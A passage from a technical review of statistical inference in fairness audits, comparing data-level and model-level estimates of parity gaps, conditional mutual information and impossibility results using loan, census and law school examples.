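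Suppose 2% of group 1 and nobody in group 0 have a repayment chance between 0.49 and 0.50. If the fitted model scores these people 0.01 too high, it approves all of them, and the estimated thresholded gap is 0.02 too high. The parity gap would be off by only 0.0002, even without a correction. In an audit with 10,000 people from each group, the margin of error for the thresholded gap is at most 0.014, so the 0.01 scoring error could leave the true value outside the interval.

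Rudoler and colleagues prove that the interval is valid under two conditions. First, each group must have few people near the cut-off c. The share whose D(x) is within a small distance ε of c must be at most Cε^κ, for some constants C and κ. Second, D̂ must be accurate enough that r^κ shrinks faster than 1/√n, where r is its largest error for any applicant and n is the size of the evaluation sample. The proof uses the fact that the true and fitted decisions can differ only for people whose D(x) is within r of the cut-off.

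The second condition is hard to meet in ordinary cases. If people are spread fairly evenly around the cut-off, κ is 1, and the model's largest error must shrink faster than 1/√n. Even a simple, correctly specified model has errors that shrink only in proportion to one over the square root of its training sample size, so the training sample would have to grow faster than the evaluation sample. This rules out splitting the data evenly between the two. If people become scarcer towards the cut-off, so that κ is 2, the requirement relaxes to n^(−1/4), but it still applies to the model's largest error rather than its average error.

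The easiest case is a population with nobody near the cut-off, such as the four kinds of borrower, whose nearest values of D are 0.401 and 0.599. The interval is then valid with enough training records, but the theorem doesn't specify how many. With 25 past borrowers of each kind, 29% of fitted models have a thresholded gap of 0.3 or 0.6. An auditor who used one of these models would report a disparity in the data of roughly 0.3 or 0.6, with a narrow margin of error, when the true thresholded gap is zero.

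Because there is no correction, the data-level estimate and interval are the same as the model-level ones for the same fitted model. Rudoler and colleagues report a thresholded parity gap of 0.176 at both levels in the census data, with an interval from 0.166 to 0.186, and a gap of 0.228 at both levels in the law student data. The calculation therefore adds nothing to a model audit here. The result is a finding about the population only if the two conditions hold, and Rudoler and colleagues did not verify them for either dataset.

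They suggest replacing the sharp cut-off with a gradual one as future work. *Kernel Smoothing of the Treatment Effect CDF* (Levy and van der Laan, 2018) did this for a similar quantity, the share of people whose expected benefit from a treatment falls below some level. Targeted learning works for the smoothed share, but smoothing adds its own bias, so the analyst has to choose how gradual to make the cut-off.

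Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, go further on a different problem, estimating the average outcome if everyone received the best treatment for them. Their smoothing gives valid intervals for the original, unsmoothed quantity. However, wrong choices matter less in their problem, because choosing wrongly between two almost equal treatments barely lowers the average outcome, whereas a wrong decision near a cut-off changes the approval count by one person.

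### Conditional mutual information near zero

Conditional mutual information causes trouble exactly where an auditor would most like an answer, when group and outcome have no link among people with the same features. Its influence function is

φ(x, g, y) = log [ p(g, y | x) / ( p(g | x) p(y | x) ) ] − I(Y; G | X)

If there is no link, the ratio is 1 for everyone, so its logarithm and the conditional mutual information are both 0. The influence function is then zero for every record, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though estimates still vary from sample to sample.

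The measure is flat at its minimum of zero, so a small difference in admission rates near that point has almost no effect on it. It was 0.082 nats for the university that admitted 70% of one group and 30% of the other. It would be 0.020 with rates of 60% and 40%, and 0.005 with rates of 55% and 45%. Each halving of the difference divides the measure by about four. Near zero, the remaining error comes from squared terms, which do not follow the normal distribution on which the 1.96 in the usual interval is based.

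With only four kinds of borrower, the auditor can use a chi-squared test to check whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. If group and outcome are unlinked, the estimate from the observed frequencies, multiplied by twice the number of records, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. The estimate is never negative, so even without a link it averages about 0.001 with 2,000 records. The census data have eleven features, so most combinations of feature values are too rare for this test.

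In 2025, Asemota and Hooker fitted the probabilities on the training half and averaged the log ratio over the evaluation half. When the fitted model includes a chance link between group and outcome, that link tends not to hold in new records, and the average log ratio falls below zero. Conditional mutual information can't be negative, yet their estimates for both the census and the law school data were −0.00, as were both ends of the intervals. In simulations, their intervals had zero coverage over a large part of the range, and they judged the method "unsuitable for inference".

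Part of that failure was in the benchmark. For the simulation with no conditional link, the 2025 version listed the true value as 0.0598 and reported that its estimates were close to zero instead. The revision gives the true value as exactly zero. In the revised simulation, the mutual information between group and outcome is about 0.060 without conditioning on the features, so the 2025 benchmark seems to have been calculated without conditioning on them.

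The revision also changes the estimator to targeted maximum likelihood estimation. The auditor fits a model that estimates the probability of each of the four combinations of group and outcome, given the features. The auditor then adjusts the strength of the fitted link between group and outcome to make the evaluation records more probable, and repeats this until the average influence function is about zero. If the model learned a link that appears in the training data only by chance, this adjustment mostly removes it. Finally, the auditor computes the conditional mutual information from the adjusted probabilities, so the estimate can't be negative.

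Rudoler and colleagues used the same fitted models to compare the two estimators in two simulations where the true value was zero. The last column shows how often a one-sided test at the 5% level wrongly found a link.

| Simulation | Estimator | Average error | Coverage | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 features, 5,000 records | 2025 | −0.0186 | 3% | 0% |
| 30 features, 5,000 records | Revised | 0.0006 | 97% | 9% |
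| 3 features, 10,000 records | 2025 | −0.0097 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 features, 10,000 records | Revised | 0.0001 | 100% | 0% |

The old estimator fails even against the correct benchmark, and the revised one is far more accurate. But when there was no link, the revised estimator's test still found one 9% of the time in one simulation and never in the other, against an intended rate of 5% in both. These rates are rough, since the simulations had only 200 and 100 repetitions, but they fit the theory, which gives no reason to expect 5%. When there was a link, confidence interval coverage also varied with the sample size and the strength of the link.

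In 2025 Asemota and Hooker concluded from census data that income and sex were conditionally independent given the features. The revised estimate of their conditional mutual information is 0.0008 nats, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0014. The interval excludes zero, but this is weak evidence of a link because the usual justification for the interval fails when the true value is exactly zero. The estimate suggests that any remaining link is small, since a university that admitted 52% of one group and 48% of the other would have the same conditional mutual information.

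Statisticians have partly solved the same problem in other settings. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) discusses widening the interval by an amount proportional to 1/√n, which restores validity, but the analyst has to choose the constant. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) uses randomization tests when the influence function vanishes. In a fairness audit, this would probably mean repeatedly reshuffling the group labels among people with similar features and checking whether the real labels give an unusually high value. The result would then depend on how well the auditor knows π(x).

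A third option is to test for independence with the statistic from *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects* (2026). Its variance stays positive when there is no link, unless every person has a group probability of exactly one half. It would work for the four kinds of borrower, whose group probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, but not for the university that recorded only the month of application, because each group makes up half of the applicants in every month. Its variance also grows without limit as group probabilities approach 0 or 1, so "husband" would be a serious problem.

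*Nonparametric inference on non-negative dissimilarity measures* (2023) is closer to what an auditor needs. It constructs estimators for non-negative measures, including measures of dependence. These estimators have a known distribution when the true value of the measure is zero. Rudoler and colleagues leave inference at conditional independence to future work.

### More than two groups

All of these estimators assume two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, which Rudoler and colleagues list as a limitation. The parity gap should not be hard to extend to several separate groups. The formula for one group's average uses only membership in that group and the probability of belonging to it, so an auditor could compute it for each group in turn, with a correction for multiple comparisons like the one Cherian and Candès use for models. Age and wealth are harder because they have no natural groups to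 average over, and an auditor who splits people at age 40 may get a different answer from one who splits them at 50.

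## Where an audit of one model misleads about the data

A data-level audit needs more data and a second fitted model, so an institution might prefer to audit its model in the usual way and treat the result as an estimate of the gap in D. The risk of doing this depends on how much error the ordinary interval leaves out.

### Two parts of the error

Write gap(f) for the model's true parity gap and gap(D) for the one in the population. Then

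estimate − gap(D) = [estimate − gap(f)] + [gap(f) − gap(D)]

The first bracket is evaluation error, which shrinks as the auditor tests more people. The second is training error, which was fixed when the bank finished training the model, so testing more people doesn't change it.

The model-level interval accounts only for the first bracket. As evaluation records accumulate, it narrows around gap(f), so its chance of containing gap(D) falls towards zero unless the two gaps are equal. More evaluation data can therefore make an auditor more confident in a wrong conclusion about the population.

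For the bank's model that ignores U, the second bracket is −0.140, the whole data-level gap. With 4,000 evaluation records, the audit's interval is about plus or minus 0.013 around zero, and the true data-level gap lies some 20 standard errors away. With only 36 records, an interval centred on zero would run from about −0.14 to 0.14 and would just reach the true gap. The smaller audit would therefore be less misleading about the borrowers.

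Survey researchers know this as the Big Data Paradox. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine. The largest survey, which recruited through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. An online panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

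The same calculation works for the bank. An auditor who ignored the model and compared repayment rates among 50 randomly chosen borrowers would typically be off by about 0.14. Testing the V-only model on 200,000 applicants provides no more evidence about the borrowers than those 50 repayment records.

The error in the Facebook survey came from reaching the wrong mix of people, whereas the bank's error comes from the feature that its model leaves out. The bank's error can occur even when the training and evaluation samples are both random, so checking that the samples are representative would not reveal it.

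Comparing scores with outcomes can reveal this. The V-only model gives group 1 an average score of 0.5, but 57% of group 1 repay. The gap is only a warning sign, because a group's outcomes can differ even from a perfect model's scores. The residual correction avoids this ambiguity.

Some recent audits state that their intervals cover only evaluation uncertainty. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which tests fairness corrections in vendor-controlled early warning systems, holds each method's learned parameters fixed, so its intervals exclude the variation from retraining. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) reports the same limit for its intervals on deepfake detectors. The limit matters more there because the benchmark also examines how demographic imbalance in the training videos affects fairness. If two detectors trained on different sets of videos have different fairness gaps, intervals for the test set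 alone cannot show that the balance of the videos caused the difference.

### A thousand training samples

Rudoler and colleagues simulated the population with four kinds of borrower to measure the effect of training error. They varied how much U affects repayment, which gave true parity gaps of 0, about 0.047 and 0.140. They used nine training sizes from 100 to 2,000 and five evaluation sizes from 250 to 4,000. For every combination, they drew 1,000 training samples and fitted a model to each sample by taking the observed repayment rate for each kind of borrower. They tested each model on 50 separate evaluation samples, for a total of 50,000 audits per combination.

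Each audit produced a model-level interval and a data-level interval, the latter by targeted learning, from the same people. The model-level interval had roughly the right coverage for the fitted model's gap, as the theory predicts. In every combination, it covered the population's gap less often than the data-level interval did.

Rudoler and colleagues plot the coverage, but their design is simple enough to calculate approximate values. When the true gap is zero, normal approximations give the following coverage of the population's gap.

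| Training records | Evaluation records | Model-level interval | Data-level interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 66% | 94% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 40% | 90% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 21% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 250 | 93% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 87% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 70% | 95% |

Because the true gap is zero, every interval that excludes zero is a false alarm about the population. With 100 training records and 4,000 evaluation records, about 79% of model-level audits would report a disparity in a population that has none. They would be correct about the model, which does treat the groups differently because of chance patterns in its 100 training records. With 250 evaluation records, the false alarm rate would be about 34%, because the wider interval more often includes zero despite the training error.

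The data-level interval can also mislead when the training set is small. With 100 training records, the errors in the outcome model and the group model are both large enough for their product to matter, and the effect becomes visible when the evaluation sample is large. The data-level interval still does far better than the model-level interval, and the problem almost disappears with 2,000 training records.

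When the true gap is 0.047, the model-level audit can also miss the disparity or get its direction wrong. With 100 training records and 4,000 evaluation records, about 72% of model-level audits would correctly find a gap in favour of group 1, about 15% would find no significant gap, and about 13% would find a significant gap in favour of group 0. The data-level audit would find the right direction about 90% of the time and almost never the wrong one.

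In this design the coverage of the model-level interval depends almost entirely on the ratio of evaluation records to training records:

training variance / evaluation variance ≈ 1.3 × (evaluation records / training records)

An auditor who splits the data evenly between training and auditing gets coverage of about 80%, whether there are 2,000 records or two million. Putting 80% of the records into training raises it to about 91%. Adding more data to both parts doesn't raise coverage, because the interval and the training error shrink together, but it does make the misses smaller. With a million records in each half, an interval that misses the true gap will usually miss it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which few institutions would care about.

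One apparent advantage of the model-level audit is that it can detect a true gap more often. With 2,000 training records, 250 evaluation records and a true gap of 0.047, it detects the gap about 37% of the time, compared with about 18% for the data-level audit. Their false alarm rates are similar, at about 7% and 5%. The model's scores carry information from 2,000 outcomes, which the correction in effect replaces with information from 250. An auditor can avoid this loss by cross-fitting, which uses all 2,250 records for both training and evaluation and would detect the gap almost 90% of the time. The comparison is therefore a reason not to rely on a single lopsided split, but only weak support for model-level inference about the population.

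On real benchmarks, a model's predictions can depend heavily on the training sample. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) resampled the training data 101 times, fitted a random forest each time, and repeated this over ten train-test splits. They measured self-consistency, the chance that two such models make the same prediction about a person. On COMPAS it was below 0.7 for about half of the people tested, which means that for each of them at least 18% of the models predicted differently from the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models split about evenly between the two predictions. The average differences in error rates between racial groups were nevertheless relatively small.

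Cooper and colleagues concluded that most of the benchmarks they examined were close to fair once they accounted for this arbitrariness, and that earlier researchers may have corrected disparities that were partly accidents of one training sample. Their results support the concern about false alarms, particularly in small datasets. But they compared error rates, so their results do not show that parity gaps in the same data are accidental.

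### Models that learn too little

The models in the four-kinds simulation are right on average, since an observed repayment rate is as likely to be too high as too low. Many practical methods produce models that are not, because they constrain the model to stop it from memorising its training data. This constraint can shift the parity gap in one direction.

Rudoler and colleagues tested this with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the remaining error. They reused the population from their study of misspecification, which had five continuous features, only one of which affected both group and outcome. They trained on between 100 and 10,000 records, always evaluated on 2,000, and repeated each setting 1,000 times.

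One experiment compared a smaller model of up to 100 shallow trees with a larger one of up to 1,000 deeper trees. Training for both stopped early if predictions for a held-out fifth of the training records no longer improved. If more flexible models learned D well enough, the two kinds of audit would soon agree and the correction would be unnecessary.

Both models understated the population's gap on average, probably because training stopped before they had learned the full effect of the feature linked to group. More training data reduced the error, but the corrected estimates had much less bias, and their intervals approached 95% coverage at smaller training sizes. The larger model still needed the correction, and the corrected results were similar for both models. With the smallest training samples, even the corrected intervals contained the population's gap less than 95% of the time.

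Even a small bias of this kind can make the model-level interval miss the true gap, especially when there are many evaluation records. Suppose a bank's method reliably produces models with parity gaps 0.02 too small, in the population where the true gap is 0.140. Ignoring all other training error, the interval would contain the true gap about 84% of the time with 500 evaluation records, 52% with 2,000 and 3% with 8,000. Averaging over many retrained models would not remove the bias, because every model has it.

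The boosted-tree result also changes the argument for data-level inference. In 2025, Asemota and Hooker compared their targeted-learning estimates with an ordinary t-test on a model's predictions. The estimates were nearly the same, and the main difference was that targeted learning gave larger variances. On that evidence, an auditor could have kept the model's estimate and widened the interval. The later simulation shows that the estimate itself can need correcting, and a wider interval around the same number would make up for the error only by luck.

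### Census and law school data

The two real datasets provide the best counterevidence. Rudoler and colleagues split 49,531 census records (the Adult data) into 29,718 for training and 19,813 for evaluation, and 20,798 law student records into 12,478 for training and 8,320 for evaluation. The groups are again men and women in the census data, and white and other students in the law school data. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

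| Measure | Data | Data-level | Model-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | Census | 0.180 (0.170 to 0.191) | 0.178 (0.170 to 0.185) |
| Parity gap | Law school | 0.192 (0.172 to 0.212) | 0.194 (0.179 to 0.208) |
| Equal opportunity gap | Census | 0.072 (0.039 to 0.105) | 0.101 (0.074 to 0.129) |
| Equal opportunity gap | Law school | 0.135 (0.120 to 0.150) | 0.127 (0.113 to 0.141) |
| Thresholded parity gap | Census | 0.176 (0.166 to 0.186) | 0.176 (0.166 to 0.186) |
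| Thresholded parity gap | Law school | 0.228 (0.204 to 0.252) | 0.228 (0.204 to 0.252) |
| Thresholded equal opportunity gap | Census | 0.122 (0.082 to 0.162) | 0.122 (0.082 to 0.162) |
| Thresholded equal opportunity gap | Law school | 0.122 (0.100 to 0.144) | 0.122 (0.100 to 0.144) |

For the parity gap, the correction moved both estimates by only 0.002. The data-level intervals are about 40% wider than the model-level ones but still far from zero, so both columns lead to the same conclusion about whether these populations contain a disparity.

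The four thresholded rows provide no evidence of agreement, because without a correction the two columns would match even if the model were badly wrong.

The largest difference is in the census equal opportunity gap. The data-level estimate of 0.072 lies just outside the model-level interval, which starts at 0.074, while the model-level estimate lies inside the data-level interval. The overlap between the intervals does not show that the difference is due to chance, because both estimates use the same people and the same fitted scores and so share much of their error, as the paired regressions did in Huang and Hooker's study of insurers. Judging whether chance explains the difference requires the margin of error of the correction itself, which Rudoler and colleagues do not report.

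Both numbers can be correct because they estimate different quantities. Among high earners in the census data, this model scores men about ten percentage points higher than women on average. If the corrected estimate is accurate, a model that had learned D would score them about seven points higher. This model's gap was too large, whereas the boosted trees' gap in the simulation was too small, so an auditor cannot assume that the error always goes in the same direction.

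The equal opportunity gap is also harder to measure in the census data because it compares only people with positive outcomes, and fewer of the census records have them. According to Asemota and Hooker, 24% of the people in the census data earned more than $50,000, while 89% of the law students passed the bar. At those rates, the comparison can use about 4,800 of the 19,813 census evaluation records and about 7,400 of the 8,320 law school records.

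How the margin of error is calculated can matter more than the choice between model and data. In 2025 Asemota and Hooker estimated the thresholded equal opportunity gap in the census data at 0.11, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.36, so they could not rule out zero. The revised estimate is 0.122, with an interval about a sixth as wide. Both versions estimate the same quantity, but the interval changed by much more than any difference between the two columns of the table.

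The close agreement on the parity gap is about what we would expect from the four-kinds example. With the same number of census records and the same split, a model that simply recorded repayment rates would have training and evaluation errors of about 0.003 each. The model-level interval would contain the population's gap only about 85% of the time, but the misses would be too small to matter next to a gap of 0.18. The real data have more features, which probably makes the training error larger, though Rudoler and colleagues also used a strong model that combined six types of learner.

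The agreement therefore shows that a good model trained on more than 12,000 records can give nearly the right answer, but we can infer little from it about small samples or crude models. Ehyaei and colleagues included both the census and the law school data in their refitting experiment. They trained each classifier on only 1,000 records, and the fairness measures varied widely from one fit to the next.

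The census result also depends on an arbitrary definition of high income. *Retiring Adult* (2021), which produced the version of the census data used here, calls the $50,000 cut-off idiosyncratic and warns that it may limit what the dataset can show about fairness more widely. The paper tested cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000 and found that the accuracy lost by making a model fair changed considerably. Equalising the groups' rates reduced accuracy much more at around $25,000 than at around $50,000. Comparing data-level and model-level estimates at several cut-offs would be more informative than their agreement at $50,000 alone, especially for equal opportunity, because a lower cut-off would leave more high earners to compare.

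### When the difference matters

The distinction between data-level and model-level inference matters most when both the training sample and the measured gap are small. Suppose an auditor finds a parity gap of 0.03, plus or minus 0.002, in a model trained on 400 past borrowers. In the four-kinds population, chance alone gives such models gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.027, so the finding is hardly any evidence of a disparity among borrowers. A gap of 0.18 would be more than six standard deviations from zero, too large for training error to plausibly explain.

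When the training sample is small, a large evaluation sample makes an audit more likely to mislead about the data. A lender can easily end up with both if it trains a model on a few hundred repaid and defaulted loans and then scores every applicant who visits its website. Measuring a parity gap requires only scores and group membership, so the lender can have 100,000 evaluation records and a tiny margin of error, even though everything it knows about repayment comes from those few hundred loans.

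The distinction also matters for models that leave out features or that developers have kept simple, even if the training sample is huge. An auditor who sees a small gap in such a model should apply the correction, using a group model that includes the missing features, and check how the gap changes before concluding that the population has no gap.

The difference is usually minor when the training sample is at least several times larger than the evaluation sample, the model predicts well for both groups, and the gap is large compared with any plausible training error. The correction then tends to be small, as it was for the parity gaps in the census and law school data. An auditor who has outcomes for the evaluation sample can calculate the correction instead of assuming it is small.

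Retraining is a less reliable check. An auditor with one dataset can retrain only on parts of it, or on resampled copies. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) proves that a test that treats the learning algorithm as a black box has limited power to judge how well the algorithm performs at a given training size, unless the available data are many times larger than that size. Judging one fitted model needs only a reasonable number of held-out records. The theorem is about predictive performance, but an auditor estimating the typical parity gap of a black-box method probably faces a similar difficulty. Data-level inference avoids this difficulty because it does not evaluate the algorithm, but it does require the two fitted models to be accurate enough.

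## Whether a disparity in the data carries over to models

A parity gap in D does not always carry over to a model trained on D. The bank that used V alone trained its model on a population with a parity gap of 0.140, and the model has no gap. This contradicts the strongest claim Rudoler and colleagues make, in their definition of data fairness, that "a violation propagates to any decision rule learned from that data". In their introduction they say only that a violation can affect such rules, and later that data-level inference supports conclusions about any accurate model. The claim about accurate models is true for scores, and a short derivation shows how accurate the scores have to be.

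### How accurate a model must be to inherit the gap

A group's average score is also a weighted average over everyone, in which people count for more if their features are typical of the group. As before, π(x) is the chance that someone with features x belongs to group 1. The difference between a model's gap and the gap in D is then

gap(f) − gap(D) = E[ (f(X) − D(X)) × w(X) ]

where w(x) = π(x)/P(G = 1) − (1 − π(x))/P(G = 0)

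A model's errors therefore change the gap only where the features lean towards one group. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, gives

| gap(f) − gap(D) | ≤ √E[(f(X) − D(X))²] × √E[w(X)²]

The first factor is the square root of the model's excess squared error, E[(f(X) − D(X))²]. This excess is the model's Brier score (the average squared difference between scores and outcomes) minus the Brier score of D, which is the lowest that any function of X can have. The second factor measures how well the features separate the groups. It equals the standard deviation of π(X) divided by P(G = 1) × P(G = 0).

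For the four kinds of borrower, π(x) is 0.8 or 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the second factor is 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2. A model with no parity gap must therefore have a Brier score at least (0.140 / 1.2)² = 0.0136 worse than the best possible. The V-only model's scores differ from D by 0.117 for every applicant, which makes its Brier score worse by exactly this minimum, so no other model without a parity gap can have a better one.

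| Excess Brier score | Possible parity gaps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 |
| 0.0001 | 0.128 to 0.152 |
| 0.001 | 0.102 to 0.178 |
| 0.0034 | 0.070 to 0.210 |
| 0.0136 | 0 to 0.280 |

A bank that gave everyone a score of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.190 for D. Removing the gap therefore gives up about 23% of the improvement the bank could get from using a model. Halving the gap gives up only a quarter as much, because the change in the gap is proportional to the square root of the excess error. For the equal opportunity gap, the same argument gives a factor of about 1.28, and removing that gap raises the Brier score by at least 0.0072.

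If the features carry no information about group, the factor is zero and every model has a parity gap of zero. The factor is largest when the features identify the group perfectly, reaching 2 for groups of equal size and about 10 for a group that makes up 1% of the population. A model that is wrong by 0.1 about everyone in that 1% and right about everyone else has an excess Brier score of only 0.0001. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has inherited the gap for a small group.

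A bank cannot calculate a model's excess error exactly because it does not know the best possible Brier score. It can find a lower bound on that error by training a better model on the same features. If the better model's Brier score is lower by 0.01 in the population, the first model's excess error is at least 0.01.

### Decisions can differ from scores

The bound applies to scores, but a bank that approves or refuses applicants also needs a cut-off. Depending on the cut-off, even a bank that knew D exactly could have no gap in its decisions.

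| Cut-off | Applicants approved | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.168 | Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.168 to 0.401 | All except U = −1, V = −1 | 90% | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.401 to 0.599 | V = +1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.599 to 0.832 | U = +1, V = +1 | 40% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Above 0.832 | Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With a cut-off of one half, the bank can drop U without making any more wrong decisions, because U never moves an applicant's chance of repayment across the cut-off.

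A cut-off of one half suits a lender that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at a repayment chance of 0.75 and should approve only applicants with U = +1 and V = +1. The gap in approvals is then 0.3, more than twice the parity gap in D.

The parity gap is the average of the thresholded gaps over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, because a score of 0.6, for example, exceeds 60% of them. Here the thresholded gap is 0.3 over two ranges that are each 0.233 wide, so the parity gap is 2 × 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.140. A parity gap in D therefore guarantees a gap in the best decisions at some cut-off, but not necessarily at the one the bank uses.

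Averaging can also hide a gap in decisions. Suppose everyone in group 1 has a 0.6 chance of repaying, while two-thirds of group 0 have a chance of 0.85 and the rest have a chance of 0.1. Both groups average 0.6, so they repay equally often and D has no parity gap. With a cut-off of 0.5, a perfect model would approve all of group 1 and only two-thirds of group 0.

### Limits on every model

Some properties of the data restrict every model. If a bank's approval rates differ greatly between groups, its decisions can be used to predict group. Suppose a bank approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Someone who guesses that approved applicants belong to group 1 and refused applicants to group 0 will be wrong about 20% of each group. In general, the average of the two groups' error rates is (1 − gap) / 2, where the gap is the difference in approval rates. A model can therefore have a large gap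 only if its features predict group well.

For the four kinds of borrower, the best guess of a borrower's group uses U and is wrong 20% of the time, so no model can have a parity gap above 0.6, however its developer trains it. Statisticians call this limit the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions. Some models trained on 25 past borrowers of each kind reached the limit by chance, with a thresholded gap of 0.6.

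*Certifying and removing disparate impact*, a 2015 paper by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, uses the link between gaps and predictability to test datasets. Its standard is the American four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Suppose a bank breaks this rule by approving 40% of group 0 and more than 50% of group 1. Its decisions then predict group with an average error across the two groups below 45%. If no predictor built from the features has an error that low, no model that approves 40% of group 0 can break the rule in group 1's favour.

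This guarantee is useful only when the features predict group poorly. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained classifiers to predict group from the other features. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in the census income data and 0.69 for race in COMPAS. No model's gap can exceed 2 × AUC − 1, where AUC is that of the best possible classifier. If these classifiers were the best possible, the limit would be 0.87 in the census data and 0.39 in COMPAS. A stronger classifier would raise both limits.

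Unequal outcome rates impose a different restriction. *Inherent trade-offs in the fair determination of risk scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that if two groups repay at different rates, a model with imperfect predictions cannot meet three requirements at once. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of a group's members who score 0.7 repay. The second is that people who repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who default do too.

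The reason is a line of algebra. Let r be a group's repayment rate, a the average score of its repayers and b the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to r, so

r = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If two groups have the same a and b but different rates r, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives 1 − a + b = 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a must be 1 and b must be 0, which means prediction is perfect. For the four kinds of borrower, D is calibrated in both groups, but the average score for repayers is 0.667 in group 1 and 0.558 in group 0, and the average for defaulters is 0.442 in group 1 and 0.333 in group 0.

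Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the corresponding result for yes-or-no predictions of reoffending. For any classifier,

false positive rate = r / (1 − r) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

where r is now the share of the group who reoffend, precision is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders not labelled high-risk. In Ceccon and colleagues' COMPAS data, 39% of white and 52% of Black defendants reoffended. Suppose a score has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 35% for both groups. It must then wrongly label 28% of white defendants who do not reoffend and 48% of Black ones. The developer of COMPAS and its critics measured different quantities, and unequal reoffending rates made it impossible to equalise all of them with imperfect predictions.

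When outcome rates differ, every imperfect model must therefore violate some fairness measure, but its developer can choose which one. The V-only model has a parity gap of zero but fails calibration by group, since its scores average 0.5 in both groups while the groups repay at 57% and 43%. This restriction on models depends on the raw gap in outcomes, not on the parity gap in D. The university that admitted 70% of one group and 30% of the other recorded only the month of application. There is no parity gap in its D, yet no model based on the month can be calibrated for both groups.

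Training for accuracy largely settles this choice by default. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2019) that a score must be close to calibrated within each group if it is nearly as accurate as the benchmark, the best score that uses both features and group. For squared error, the average calibration error is at most the square root of the score's excess error over this benchmark. The V-only model's calibration error is 0.070 in each group, within its limit of 0.117. As a score approaches the benchmark, each group's average score approaches its actual outcome rate, so the parity gap approaches the raw gap. A lender whose features omit something important, like the one Coots and colleagues studied, may stay far from the benchmark even if it learns D perfectly.

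### Experiments on data and models

The theory doesn't establish how closely disparities in models trained by ordinary methods match those in their data. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, compared disparities before and after training. They used four algorithms and five datasets, some with two protected attributes, which gave 32 combinations. They shuffled and split the data 50 times for each combination, for a total of 1,600 evaluations. For the data, they measured the difference or ratio between the groups' recorded outcome rates in the training set, which is a version of the raw gap, not the gap in D. For the models, they made the same comparison using predictions on the test set.

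When Shome and colleagues trained on 60% of the training set, 15 of the 32 correlations between the data and model ratios were significantly positive and none was significantly negative. With the full training set, only two were significantly positive and five were significantly negative. The lowest was −0.577, for decision trees and race in the census data. They infer that models with enough data can avoid some of the bias in their training sets.

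The data split offers a simpler explanation. The training set holds 75% of the records and the test set holds the other 25%. If the training set has an unusually large disparity, the test set must have an unusually small one, because together they make up the whole dataset. A model's predictions on the test set partly reflect that smaller disparity. The correlation between average outcomes in the training sample and the test set is exactly −1 when the model trains on the full training set, about −0.5 when it trains on 60% of it, and about −0.16 when it trains on 10%. This lowers the correlation between data and model measures as the training sample grows, whether or not the models avoid any bias.

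The correlations also concern chance differences between splits of one dataset, so they do not show whether a dataset with a large disparity tends to produce models with large disparities. Testing that would require comparing many datasets. Shome and colleagues call their results exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests.

Another experiment varied the number of features and found no consistent relation between data and model disparities. Recorded outcome rates do not depend on which features an analyst includes, so they could not have changed with the models. The parity gap in D does depend on the features and would be a better measure for this purpose.

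A single dataset can also produce different disparities in simple and complex models. *DispaRisk* (Vasquez, Domeniconi and Rangwala, 2024) estimated how uncertain the best model of each type remains about the outcome, and compared this uncertainty between groups. A simple model might predict loan approvals well in cities, where they depend mostly on credit scores, and badly in rural areas, where they depend on combinations of features that the model cannot represent.

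Vasquez and colleagues tested four types of neural network on each of three datasets: 299,285 census records, 50,000 images of people and 24,802 tweets. In the images, people whom annotators perceived as masculine were police officers 6.1 percentage points more often. The MobileNet models, which are designed to be small, had the largest parity gap in predicting this occupation, and the vision transformers had the smallest. The paper contradicts itself about the census data, reporting first that linear models had the smallest gap and then that they reduced the disparity least. Only two models represented each type, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The experiment supports the claim that model types pass on disparities differently, but not a general ranking of the types.

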